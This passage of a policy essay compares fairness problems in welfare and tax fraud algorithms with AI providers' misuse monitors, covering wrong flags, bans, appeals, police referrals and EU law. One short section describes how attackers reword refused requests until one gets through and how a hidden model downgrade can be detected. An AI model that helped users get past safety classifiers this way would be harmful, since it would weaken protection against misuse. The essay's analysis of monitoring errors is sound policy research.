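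Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and, because of a mistake by the city, the data used to train it. To test the effect of language, the journalists made two copies of the data that were identical except that everyone spoke poor Dutch in one and good Dutch in the other. The model put 2.22 times as many people above the high-risk threshold in the poor-Dutch copy. In a similar test, it flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. When the journalists changed several characteristics at once, it flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men.

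This is a good way to find out what a model reacts to, because both copies contain the same people. But it doesn't measure how often the model flags people wrongly. The city withheld the results of its investigations, so the journalists couldn't check whether people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often.

The city's evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. In random checks, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, some unintentionally. If the 50% refers to the share of investigations that found a broken rule, about 32 of every 100 people the model selected had broken a rule and 68 had not.

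Part of the problem was the training data, which came from past investigations. Some of these began with a random draw, some with anonymous tips, and some with a decision to investigate a certain group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The data included 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age affected the scores more than any other variable, and younger people scored higher.

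Such data can mislead a model even if investigators judged every case correctly. Suppose 40% of investigations prompted by tips find fraud, but only 10% of those in neighbourhood sweeps do. If the city investigated most of the women because of tips and most of the men in sweeps, the model would learn that women are riskier, even though the data would show only that tips are better than sweeps at finding fraud.

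The errors can also feed back into the next model. In this invented example, two groups break the rules equally often, but the city checks one of them more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Residents who broke a rule | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Residents the city checks | 800 | 200 |
| Offenders it catches | 40 | 10 |
| Apparent offence rate if everyone unchecked counts as honest | 0.4% | 0.1% |

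A model trained on the last row would rate group A as four times as risky as the other group. If the city then allocated its checks by apparent risk, it would again carry out four-fifths of them on group A and get the same result. If the city instead calculated each group's rate among the people it checked, it would get the correct rate of 5% for both groups, but only if it had chosen those people at random within each group.

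Rotterdam changed the model's variables four times before suspending it in 2021. The city later agreed that the Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

### Tax audits of Black Americans

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race, but it has audited Black taxpayers far more often than others. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. They used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black, and tested the method on taxpayers in North Carolina whose self-reported race they could look up.

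The lower estimate is that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a ratio of 2.9. The upper estimate of that ratio is 4.7. Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes. Among them, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black taxpayers and 1.04% of others.

Elzayn and colleagues also had almost 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. Ordinary audits reveal errors only among people the IRS already suspected, but random audits show how common errors are among everyone else. The researchers could therefore compare people who had underreported similar amounts of tax. The IRS audited Black EITC claimants more often than other claimants at every level of underreporting, including none. The audit rate among claimants who had underreported nothing is the closest to a false positive rate, because those people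 owed no additional tax.

To explain the gap, the researchers simulated other ways to choose the same number of EITC claimants for audit.

| How claimants are ranked for audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's real selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
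| Predicted underreporting of all taxes | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual underreporting of all taxes | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing what the system looks for reverses which group gets more audits, even if nobody mentions race. Black claimants more often listed a child who didn't meet the credit's rules (on an estimated 26.6% of returns, compared with 16.3% for others), so a search for wrongly claimed credits finds more Black claimants. The claimants with the most unreported business income were disproportionately non-Black.

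The IRS had practical reasons to focus on credits. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The agency also faced political pressure. In a 2024 letter, Treasury's Audit Disparities Subcommittee wrote that outside demands to crack down on overpayments had influenced how IRS staff set the audit algorithms.

The choice of target explains only part of the gap, because the actual gap was wider than the one produced by ranking people by the credits they had really overclaimed. Prediction errors probably added to it. The IRS uses birth records to help check whether a child belongs to the claimant, and the father's details were missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. An honest father could look suspicious because the birth record was incomplete.

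The IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, reports that the IRS has since cut EITC audits, introduced a new scoring model and begun work on two others, but had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. Fewer audits mean fewer wrong ones in total, but the ratio between the groups could stay the same.

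### Why measures of fairness conflict

A system can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another. The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The company that developed COMPAS replied, accurately, that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups.

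Chouldechova explained why with a formula that connects four quantities. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the precision (short for positive predictive value), TPR the share of offenders whom the system flags (the true positive rate), and N the number of people in the group. The system correctly flags p × TPR × N offenders. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N honest people gives

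false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and detection rate, the last two terms are the same for both groups. Their false positive rates must then differ whenever their base rates differ, unless the system makes no wrong flags or catches nobody.

Suppose a welfare office flags 80% of offenders in each of two groups, and half of its flags are correct in both.

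| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Offenders | 2,000 (20%) | 500 (5%) |
| Offenders flagged | 1,600 | 400 |
| Honest people flagged | 1,600 | 400 |
| All honest people | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 4.2% |

An honest person in group A is almost five times as likely to be flagged, although flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups. The office could instead aim for a false positive rate of 10% in each group and still catch 80% of offenders. Flags would then be correct 67% of the time in group A and 30% of the time in group B. Investigators who noticed this would have a reason to take flags on group A more seriously, so they would still treat the two groups unequally after the flag.

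In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the tool had the same precision and detection rate for both groups, the formula implies that it would wrongly rate Black defendants as high-risk about 1.6 times as often as white defendants. COMPAS actually detected a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants, which raised the ratio further.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions:

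- Scores mean the same thing in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are offenders.
- Offenders have the same average score in each group.
- Honest people have the same average score in each group.

A short calculation shows the conflict. If scores mean what they should, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of offenders and y the average score of honest people. Then

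p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation has to hold for each group's value of p. That requires either equal base rates or perfect prediction (x = 1 and y = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to one of these two cases. The result applies to human judges as much as to algorithms.

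But the theorem doesn't justify every gap. Better predictions can reduce wrong flags in both groups. The base rates may also be wrong, since such data usually count a new arrest as reoffending, and police arrest more people where they patrol more. In the tax case, the IRS made a policy decision about what to look for, which the theorem didn't require.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

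Amsterdam knew about these problems when it developed Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications. The model used 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded gender, ethnic background or other protected characteristics. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could request bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

The city let Lighthouse Reports examine the model and ran the journalists' tests on its confidential data. The journalists calculated several measures of fairness for the original version.

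| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in every row except the last, where a flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch. Judging by the figures, staff considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. With base rates that different, no imperfect model could have produced equal figures for both groups in all four rows. The base rates are also doubtful, because the city admitted that staff used subjective judgement to decide what was worth investigating.

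The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear the same share of unnecessary investigations. It argued that the last row mainly measured efficiency.

To correct the model, staff changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that deserved investigation counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less otherwise. For cases that didn't deserve investigation, they did the opposite. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data. In tests on earlier applications, nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants were then wrongly flagged. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and the model became less fair to full-time parents, whom staff had not tried to protect.

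Between June and August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found something hardly improved. The city announced in November that it would shelve the pilot.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. That would explain the extra investigations but not the change in who was wrongly flagged. The people who applied that summer may have differed from earlier applicants, so a correction fitted to the earlier group might not suit them. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results exactly.

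In an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, de Koning sees Smart Check as progress toward a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while de Zwart thinks it endangered recipients' rights in a way that no technical adjustment could fix. The pilot showed that one correction failed, but this doesn't settle their disagreement, because de Zwart's objection would apply even to a model with equal error rates.

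### The UK's checks on benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) still uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model refers requests it scores as high-risk to staff, who decide whether to pay without seeing the score. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups using requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It counts a referral as correct if staff then refuse the payment.

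| Group, and comparison group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24, compared with 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65, compared with 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples, compared with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The nationality figures are a real example of the conflict Chouldechova describes. Precision was about the same for both groups, but the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so it must have wrongly referred them more than twice as often. DWP could defend this as the result of different fraud rates.

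That defence doesn't work for people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and it was wrong about them more often too.

DWP's own test seems flawed because it counts a result as good if both figures are above 1 or both are below 1. The figures for couples pass, even though couples are referred only slightly less often and their referrals are more likely to be wrong. If 40% of referrals of single claimants were correct, only about 10% of referrals of couples would be.

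DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination and promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. For requests that the model referred and staff approved, the median delay was one day, which makes these errors less harmful than ones that lead to a long investigation. But age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could analyse, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional questions about the others.

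In August 2026, the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model. Its report, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), accepts DWP's assurance that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. This rules out the direct use of nationality seen in the Dutch childcare-benefit model, but a model can have a disparate impact without such an input. The IMA concluded that EU citizens with rights under the withdrawal agreements faced no increased risk of disadvantage. It relied partly on classified information, so outsiders can't tell how it reconciled that conclusion with the figure of 2.27.

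### What applies to misuse monitors

The formula applies to any system that flags people. Suppose one in 1,000 users who regularly ask about toxins is an attacker, compared with one in 10,000 other users. If a monitor had the same precision and detection rate for both groups, it would wrongly flag legitimate users in the toxin group about ten times as often as other legitimate users. This is roughly the gap that Google DeepMind and Reflection AI measured between harmless security requests and ordinary coding. Such a gap might therefore reflect a real difference in risk, or it might come from a classifier that is too sensitive to the topic. Nobody can tell which without knowing the base rates.

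Proxies are harder to avoid in misuse monitoring than in welfare fraud detection. Rotterdam could drop its language variables and still have hundreds of others. A toxicologist's questions reveal their profession much as a language test reveals a migrant background, but misuse monitoring has to examine what users ask about.

A provider could also create a feedback loop if it trained a monitor on accounts it had already banned. Reviewers who mostly open accounts that ask about toxins will find most of their attackers there, even if there are just as many elsewhere. They may also mistake some toxicologists for attackers, and the next monitor would learn from those mistakes. A welfare investigator can often clear an innocent person by checking a bank statement, but a reviewer who looks further into a toxicologist's account will mostly find more toxicology, which does little to clear them. Anthropic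 has said that its study of 832 banned accounts helped shape its safeguards, but neither it nor OpenAI has published enough about its training data to show whether such a loop exists.

The tax study suggests that providers should also examine what they use a monitor to detect. A classifier trained to detect restricted topics will burden the people who work on them, however accurate it is. If it were trained to detect signs of an attack in progress, the errors would fall on different users, as happened when Elzayn and colleagues changed the target from overclaimed credits to total unpaid tax.

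AI providers can't easily copy these studies, though, because they rarely learn what a user did with an answer, whereas a tax auditor can usually establish whether a child lived with a taxpayer. The difference is partly one of degree, since Amsterdam's labels were subjective and DWP counts its staff's decisions as correct. But the most useful evidence in the tax study came from thorough checks on randomly chosen people, and a provider could read every message in randomly chosen accounts without finding out whether the users had a harmful purpose.

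Providers also seldom know a user's profession. The IRS doesn't know taxpayers' race either, but researchers could estimate it from names and addresses, which are separate from the errors on a tax return. Guessing a user's profession from their questions would be circular. If a provider classed everyone who asked 20 questions about poisons as a toxicologist, the group would include some poisoners and miss the toxicologists who only asked for help with slides.

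### Which groups the law protects

Even if a provider measured these gaps, discrimination law would protect only some of the affected groups. The UK's Equality Act covers nine grounds, including race, sex, age and disability. It doesn't cover profession, and neither does most other discrimination law. A monitor could therefore flag toxicologists, penetration testers or journalists far more often than other users without legally discriminating against them.

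People in some professions might be able to argue that a monitor indirectly discriminated by sex. For example, most social workers in the UK are women, so a monitor that often flagged case notes about child abuse could disadvantage women.

People whose language or dialect leads to wrong flags have a stronger case. Lighthouse Reports quotes the Netherlands Institute of Human Rights as finding that selecting people as high-risk because of their language "constitutes indirect discrimination on the basis of origin (and thus race)". The same reasoning could apply to speakers of African American English or Palestinian Arabic. Their claims could still fail, because UK and EU law generally allow indirect discrimination that is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing attacks is clearly a legitimate aim, so the dispute would probably be about whether the provider could have prevented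 them with fewer wrong flags.

The position of scientists in regions where a provider doesn't offer its models is less clear. A rule based on location mostly affects people of certain nationalities, even though it isn't based on nationality. The Equality Act's definition of race includes nationality, although DWP's assessment says nationality isn't a protected characteristic.

Some people would have a legal claim over only some of the flags they receive. For example, a toxicologist who writes imperfect English might be able to challenge the extra flags caused by their phrasing, but probably not those caused by asking about poisons.

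## What a wrong flag costs and how often it is reversed

When the UK's benefits department wrongly referred a request for an advance payment, the claimant typically waited one extra day. For an AI user, the consequences of a wrong flag can range from losing a few seconds to a visit from the police.

### From a slow answer to a police report

The table lists the consequences roughly from mildest to most severe, with a toxicologist as the example.

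| Consequence | Does the provider tell the user? | What the toxicologist loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delay while a check runs | Not necessarily | A little time |
| Refusal | Yes, but often without a specific reason | One answer |
| Fallback | Usually | Some of the answer's quality |
| Warning | Yes, but not always which request caused it | Nothing at first, but further flags may lead to a ban |
| Account-level check | At OpenAI, only when a response failed the check | Time, and sometimes answers on unrelated subjects |
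| Ban | Yes | The account, and possibly the saved conversations |
| Report to the police | OpenAI does not say that it will | Privacy, and possibly liberty |

A fallback usually does less harm than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. It comes later in the table because a user who misses the notice may rely on the weaker model's answer, believing it is the best available.

The mild consequences can still waste more time in total than the severe ones. If 50,000 specialists each lose ten minutes a week to refusals, together they lose about 8,300 hours a week. If the provider also wrongly bans 50 of them and each loses a week's work, that adds 2,000 hours, though those 50 can't avoid the loss by rewording a question.

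A warning does little harm if the user knows what to change. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, sergeykomlev describes using Codex to build a tool that let customers export their own account records. About a day later, the developer received a warning for cyber abuse. OpenAI upheld it on appeal without saying which request had caused it or which rule applied, so the developer can only guess which ordinary feature to avoid. These claims are unverified, but a staff member replied that clearer information would be useful and that there was no timeline for providing it.

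A ban can also affect past work and other people. Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal, export their data or delete their account, but it may restrict the export depending on the violation. A toxicologist banned over questions about nerve agents might lose the case notes that would help explain those questions. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, including members whose accounts are in good standing. Any member can request a review.

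### When a company calls the police

OpenAI describes its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained staff read it in context. The staff may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to specialists. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user who later carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. It did not tell the police then because staff saw no credible and imminent planning. After the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had begun loosening its criteria for police referrals several months earlier and would now report such an account (O'Leary, 2026). A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI refers them to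 the police.

This change should catch some attackers whom the old rule missed, but it also removes details that helped to distinguish a plan from a dark mood or a crime novel. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison, and Bot Mutiny (2026), in *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, adds that it gave no breakdown. With hundreds of millions of users, a user's risk of being referred in a quarter is around one in a million or lower. Nobody outside OpenAI and the police knows how many of the people referred had planned any violence.

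Anthropic also reports users. In October 2026, Florida deputies arrested a woman at home after she allegedly threatened, in a chat with Claude, to "shoot up" a sheriff's office (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). The arrest report describes an automated flag followed by human review, but Anthropic had not confirmed the case, according to *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026). In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two such reports in six weeks and notes that Anthropic has published no threshold for either. Neither case is evidence of a wrong flag.

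The main danger of a mistaken report is the police visit. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), which supports a legal duty to report serious threats, concedes that police can startle people when they arrive and that this can lead to serious harm. It proposes that experts screen the conversations first, which would make mistaken visits less frequent but not less dangerous.

Reports of child sexual abuse material follow a separate route that doesn't require an imminent threat. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. Most came from matching known images, but 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images. In those cases, nobody has already confirmed that a similar image is illegal, so the classifier's accuracy and any human review matter more. Anthropic publishes no error rate for this classifier.

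### People who stop asking

Monitoring can also affect people who are never flagged. The best-known evidence is Jonathon Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the NSA's surveillance. Penney looked at articles on terrorism-related topics that readers might fear would draw the government's attention. Views fell abruptly after the disclosures, and the longer-term trend turned downward.

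Reading an encyclopedia article about terrorism is legal and almost always harmless, so most of the readers who stayed away had probably done nothing wrong. But page views don't show why people stayed away, and interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. Penney compared the terrorism articles with other Wikipedia articles, which helps account for general changes in traffic but is less useful for changes in interest in terrorism itself.

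The study doesn't show how AI users behave. They might be less cautious, since many treat a chatbot as a private assistant, or more cautious, since their account can include their name and past questions. Deterred users would be missing from every statistic on flags and appeals. If a toxicologist stops asking about lethal doses after a warning, that looks like a successful intervention in the provider's data. Providers could check for deterrence by comparing how often people asked about sensitive but permitted subjects before and after the Florida arrest made the news.

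### The safeguard that users couldn't see

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development. An AI researcher could know that the safeguard existed but not when it applied to their work.

Researchers objected within a day. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some complained the restriction would slow AI development. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that only the company with the best model should have to stop using it for such work. Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. Flagged requests in its apps would openly fall back to Opus 4.8, and software using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

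Anthropic justified the restriction partly by its ban on using Claude to build competing systems and partly by national security. It said the safeguard did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. As with biology fallbacks, the affected requests could be a small share of all requests but a large share of those from one profession.

A serious argument for secrecy is that someone who sees a refusal can reword the request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past the safeguard, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will succeed. An attacker who can't tell which attempts failed has a harder job. But an attacker who suspects a downgrade can test for it with questions that only the stronger model answers correctly, while an honest user has no reason to run such a test.

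Users can't contest a sanction they don't know about. They may blame a poor answer on the model or on their own question. A researcher comparing AI models could publish results for Fable 5 that partly describe a weaker model. Because nobody complains, the provider also loses its easiest way to learn about mistakes and may conclude that the safeguard works. OpenAI's rerouting of Codex users in February 2026 had a similar problem, and one subscriber found out only by reading detailed logs.

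Anthropic's general rules could allow sanctions of this kind. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes the company as saying it may throttle access, or block or modify the model's outputs, when someone breaks the rules. ConductAtlas interprets this as permission to change answers without notice, but the quoted passage neither promises notice nor rules it out.

### Anthropic's bans, appeals and reversals

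Bans are visible, so users can appeal them. Anthropic first published counts in February 2025 and updated them in the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 versions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
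| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each rose about eightfold, but reversals rose 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain why reversals rose faster. It may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or corrected one faulty rule that had caught thousands of people at once.

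The published figures don't show what share of bans were wrong, because they don't show how many wrongly banned users appealed. That share can't be inferred from the 10.6% figure or from the 0.4% of bans that Anthropic reversed (42,000 out of 11.4 million). If 60,000 bans were wrong, everyone affected appealed, and reviewers reversed 70% of the wrong bans, there would be 42,000 reversals, and 0.5% of all bans would have been wrong. If 600,000 bans were wrong but only a tenth of those users appealed, the same reversal rate would also produce 42,000 reversals, but 5.3% of all bans would have been wrong.

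Even 5.3% would not be a false positive rate. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate that rate because the company doesn't publish how many legitimate users it has.

Appeals are also an imperfect test. Reviewers can uphold a wrong ban, as Meta's second reviewer did with the newspaper's report on the Taliban. Anthropic warns on its help page that replies can be slow, so some appeals may still have been waiting when it counted. If so, more than 10.6% of decided appeals succeeded. The count would also miss any mistakes that Anthropic corrected without an appeal.

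The bans also have mixed grounds, since Anthropic bans people for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service or its regional restrictions. Someone who wins an appeal by proving that they live in a supported country was wrongly banned, but not necessarily because a misuse monitor misclassified their questions. Spammers may also account for many of the bans. If 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were fakes created in bulk, even 60,000 wrong bans would be 4.3% of the rest.

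The figures are not broken down by topic, profession or language, so we can't tell how many toxicologists, for example, the 42,000 include. Anthropic could publish the reason for each reversed ban without revealing how its monitors work. That would at least separate location disputes from misread questions.

### Figures from other companies

The headline figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover government requests for data and reports on child safety, but not bans or appeals. OpenAI also files an annual report under EU law, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counted some warnings as suspensions. The suspension counts therefore combine people who received a warning with people who temporarily lost access.

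Google's equivalent EU report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, the services that EU regulators had placed under their strictest rules. It doesn't cover the Gemini chatbot, so it offers no comparison there.

Social media companies publish more. Tumblr approved 42% of user appeals (3,488 of 8,288) in the second half of 2025, according to *Appeals by Reporters* from its owner, Automattic. This doesn't show that Tumblr makes four times as many mistakes as Anthropic, because Tumblr's appeals also concern single posts, and people may appeal more selectively when they can see which post the company removed.

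### What happened when Discord skipped human review

Between May and July 2026, the chat platform Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts. *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the bans to a bug in the moderation system. The system flagged harmless images, including spreadsheets and chessboards, as harmful content, and the bans bypassed human review. Discord fixed the bug and began restoring the accounts.

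Even hurried human reviewers would probably have stopped most of these bans, because a person can recognise a chessboard in a second. They would also have noticed within days that the same mistake kept recurring. Without reviewers, the users who lost their accounts were probably the first to see the pattern.

Human review works best when the classifier has misread the content, as with chessboards, résumés or an unfamiliar dialect. It would help a toxicologist less, because in that case the user's purpose is what is unclear.

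Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in six months amount to about 63,000 a day. If each took five minutes to check, reviewing them all would take more than 650 people working eight hours every day. Anthropic could reduce this work by reviewing groups of linked accounts together, but it doesn't say how many of the bans a person examined.

### What European law offers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies that carry or store what users provide. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a hosting service to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it suspends or closes their account, or suspends the service "in whole or in part", because their content is illegal or breaks its terms. The article doesn't mention fallbacks, though a biologist might argue that a fallback withdraws part of the service.

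Warnings aren't on the list either. OpenAI reports them as suspensions, and the developer with the export tool could cite that to argue that the list covers them, although the company may have chosen that category only because the official form had no better one.

A more basic dispute is whether an AI chat service is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is one because it stores users' prompts and the custom chatbots that users build. They acknowledge that scholars disagree about how to classify even ordinary search engines under the law.

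On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which put it under the DSA's strictest rules. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. This leaves it unclear whether the rules cover ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could count as a system related to the search engine, which would bring it into OpenAI's risk assessments. They also note that the Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not private messaging.

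The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* says that OpenAI must start assessing risks, including those to fundamental rights, by January 2027. Vetted researchers will be able to request data to study these risks. If the designation covers the chat function, they could ask how flags differ by language or topic. They couldn't ask Anthropic on the same basis, because Anthropic puts Claude's EU audience well below the threshold of 45 million monthly users. ChatGPT's search function has about 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

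The DSA also lets users complain to the company and take disputes to independent out-of-court bodies. These rules cover online platforms, which distribute users' content to the public, so they fit private chats poorly. OpenAI nevertheless includes ChatGPT in its DSA report and says users can challenge certain decisions this way. Anthropic is more cautious, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law.

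An independent appeals body can do little without the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content that led to the decision. If that content is a private chat, the only other copy would be the user's, and a ban may restrict access to it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data whether or not the DSA applies, including any conversation or flag linked to an identifiable user. Article 22 restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. If the company relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision, the person can demand human review and contest the outcome.

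A single refusal is unlikely to be significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. A ban that cuts a programmer off from their main working tool is more likely to qualify. But OpenAI says trained staff assess flagged accounts, and if their review is more than a formality, its bans are not solely automated and Article 22 would not cover them. Article 22 would be more useful against bans like Discord's.

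The GDPR's right of access may help more with hidden sanctions. Under Article 15, people can ask a company for the data it holds about them without showing that it has made a decision against them. A toxicologist could use this right to look for a flag on their account that the provider had not told them about. The right has exceptions, and a provider would probably resist disclosing anything that showed attackers how its monitor works.

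## Ways to reduce wrong flags, and whom they leave out

A provider could avoid all wrong flags by switching off its monitor. Anthropic went nearly to the other extreme with Claude Fable 5, blocking almost all biology on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. This argument holds only if a flag prevents enough harm, and a short calculation shows how much.

### How much harm a flag has to prevent

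The test is the same as for Anthropic's bans on scientists, but p is now the monitor's precision, B the harm that a flag prevents when the user is an attacker, and C the cost of a wrong flag to a legitimate user. A flag is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

In the invented example with 10 million users, precision was 4.3%, so the monitor made about 22 wrong flags for each attacker it caught (95.7 / 4.3). B therefore has to be more than about 22 times C.

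A fallback usually passes this test. If it costs a toxicologist $5 of working time, it has to prevent about $111 of harm per attacker, and a single poisoning does far more harm than that. A ban might cost the toxicologist $2,500, so it has to prevent about $55,000 of harm per attacker. That may still be small compared with the value of a life, but since the provider could have used a fallback instead, the ban should get credit only for the additional harm it prevents.

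Suppose the average flagged attacker would do $20,000 of harm with the stronger model's help. A fallback prevents 60% of that harm. A ban prevents another 5%, because many banned attackers open a new account.

| Measure | Harm it must prevent per attacker | Harm it prevents per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback for everyone flagged | $111 | $12,000 |
| Ban as well, for everyone flagged | $55,000 | $1,000 |
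| Ban as well, but only after staff review, if 80% of those banned are attackers | $620 | $1,000 |

The fallback is easily worth it, and the ban is worth it only after a review.

The second row would change if the average attacker did more harm. If that harm were $2 million, the extra 5% would be $100,000, and the provider should ban everyone it flags. So the argument depends heavily on the average harm, which nobody knows. Anthropic reports that a group linked to Russian espionage stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, but it also says its published cases are not typical misuse. A provider that estimated the average from such cases would overestimate how much harm a flag prevents.

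In biology, a very rare catastrophe could account for most of the average harm. If one in 10,000 flagged attackers would otherwise kill 1,000 people, and we value each life at $10 million, the average harm per flagged attacker is $1 million. Banning everyone would then almost break even. If only one in 10 million would, the average is $1,000 and the ban costs far too much. I don't see how anyone could currently tell these two cases apart.

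The formula also doesn't account for who bears the burden of wrong flags. Everyone benefits when a provider stops a poisoner, but in the invented example specialists are 0.5% of users and receive half of the wrong flags. The provider sets the threshold, and it loses a subscription if an honest toxicologist gives up and leaves.

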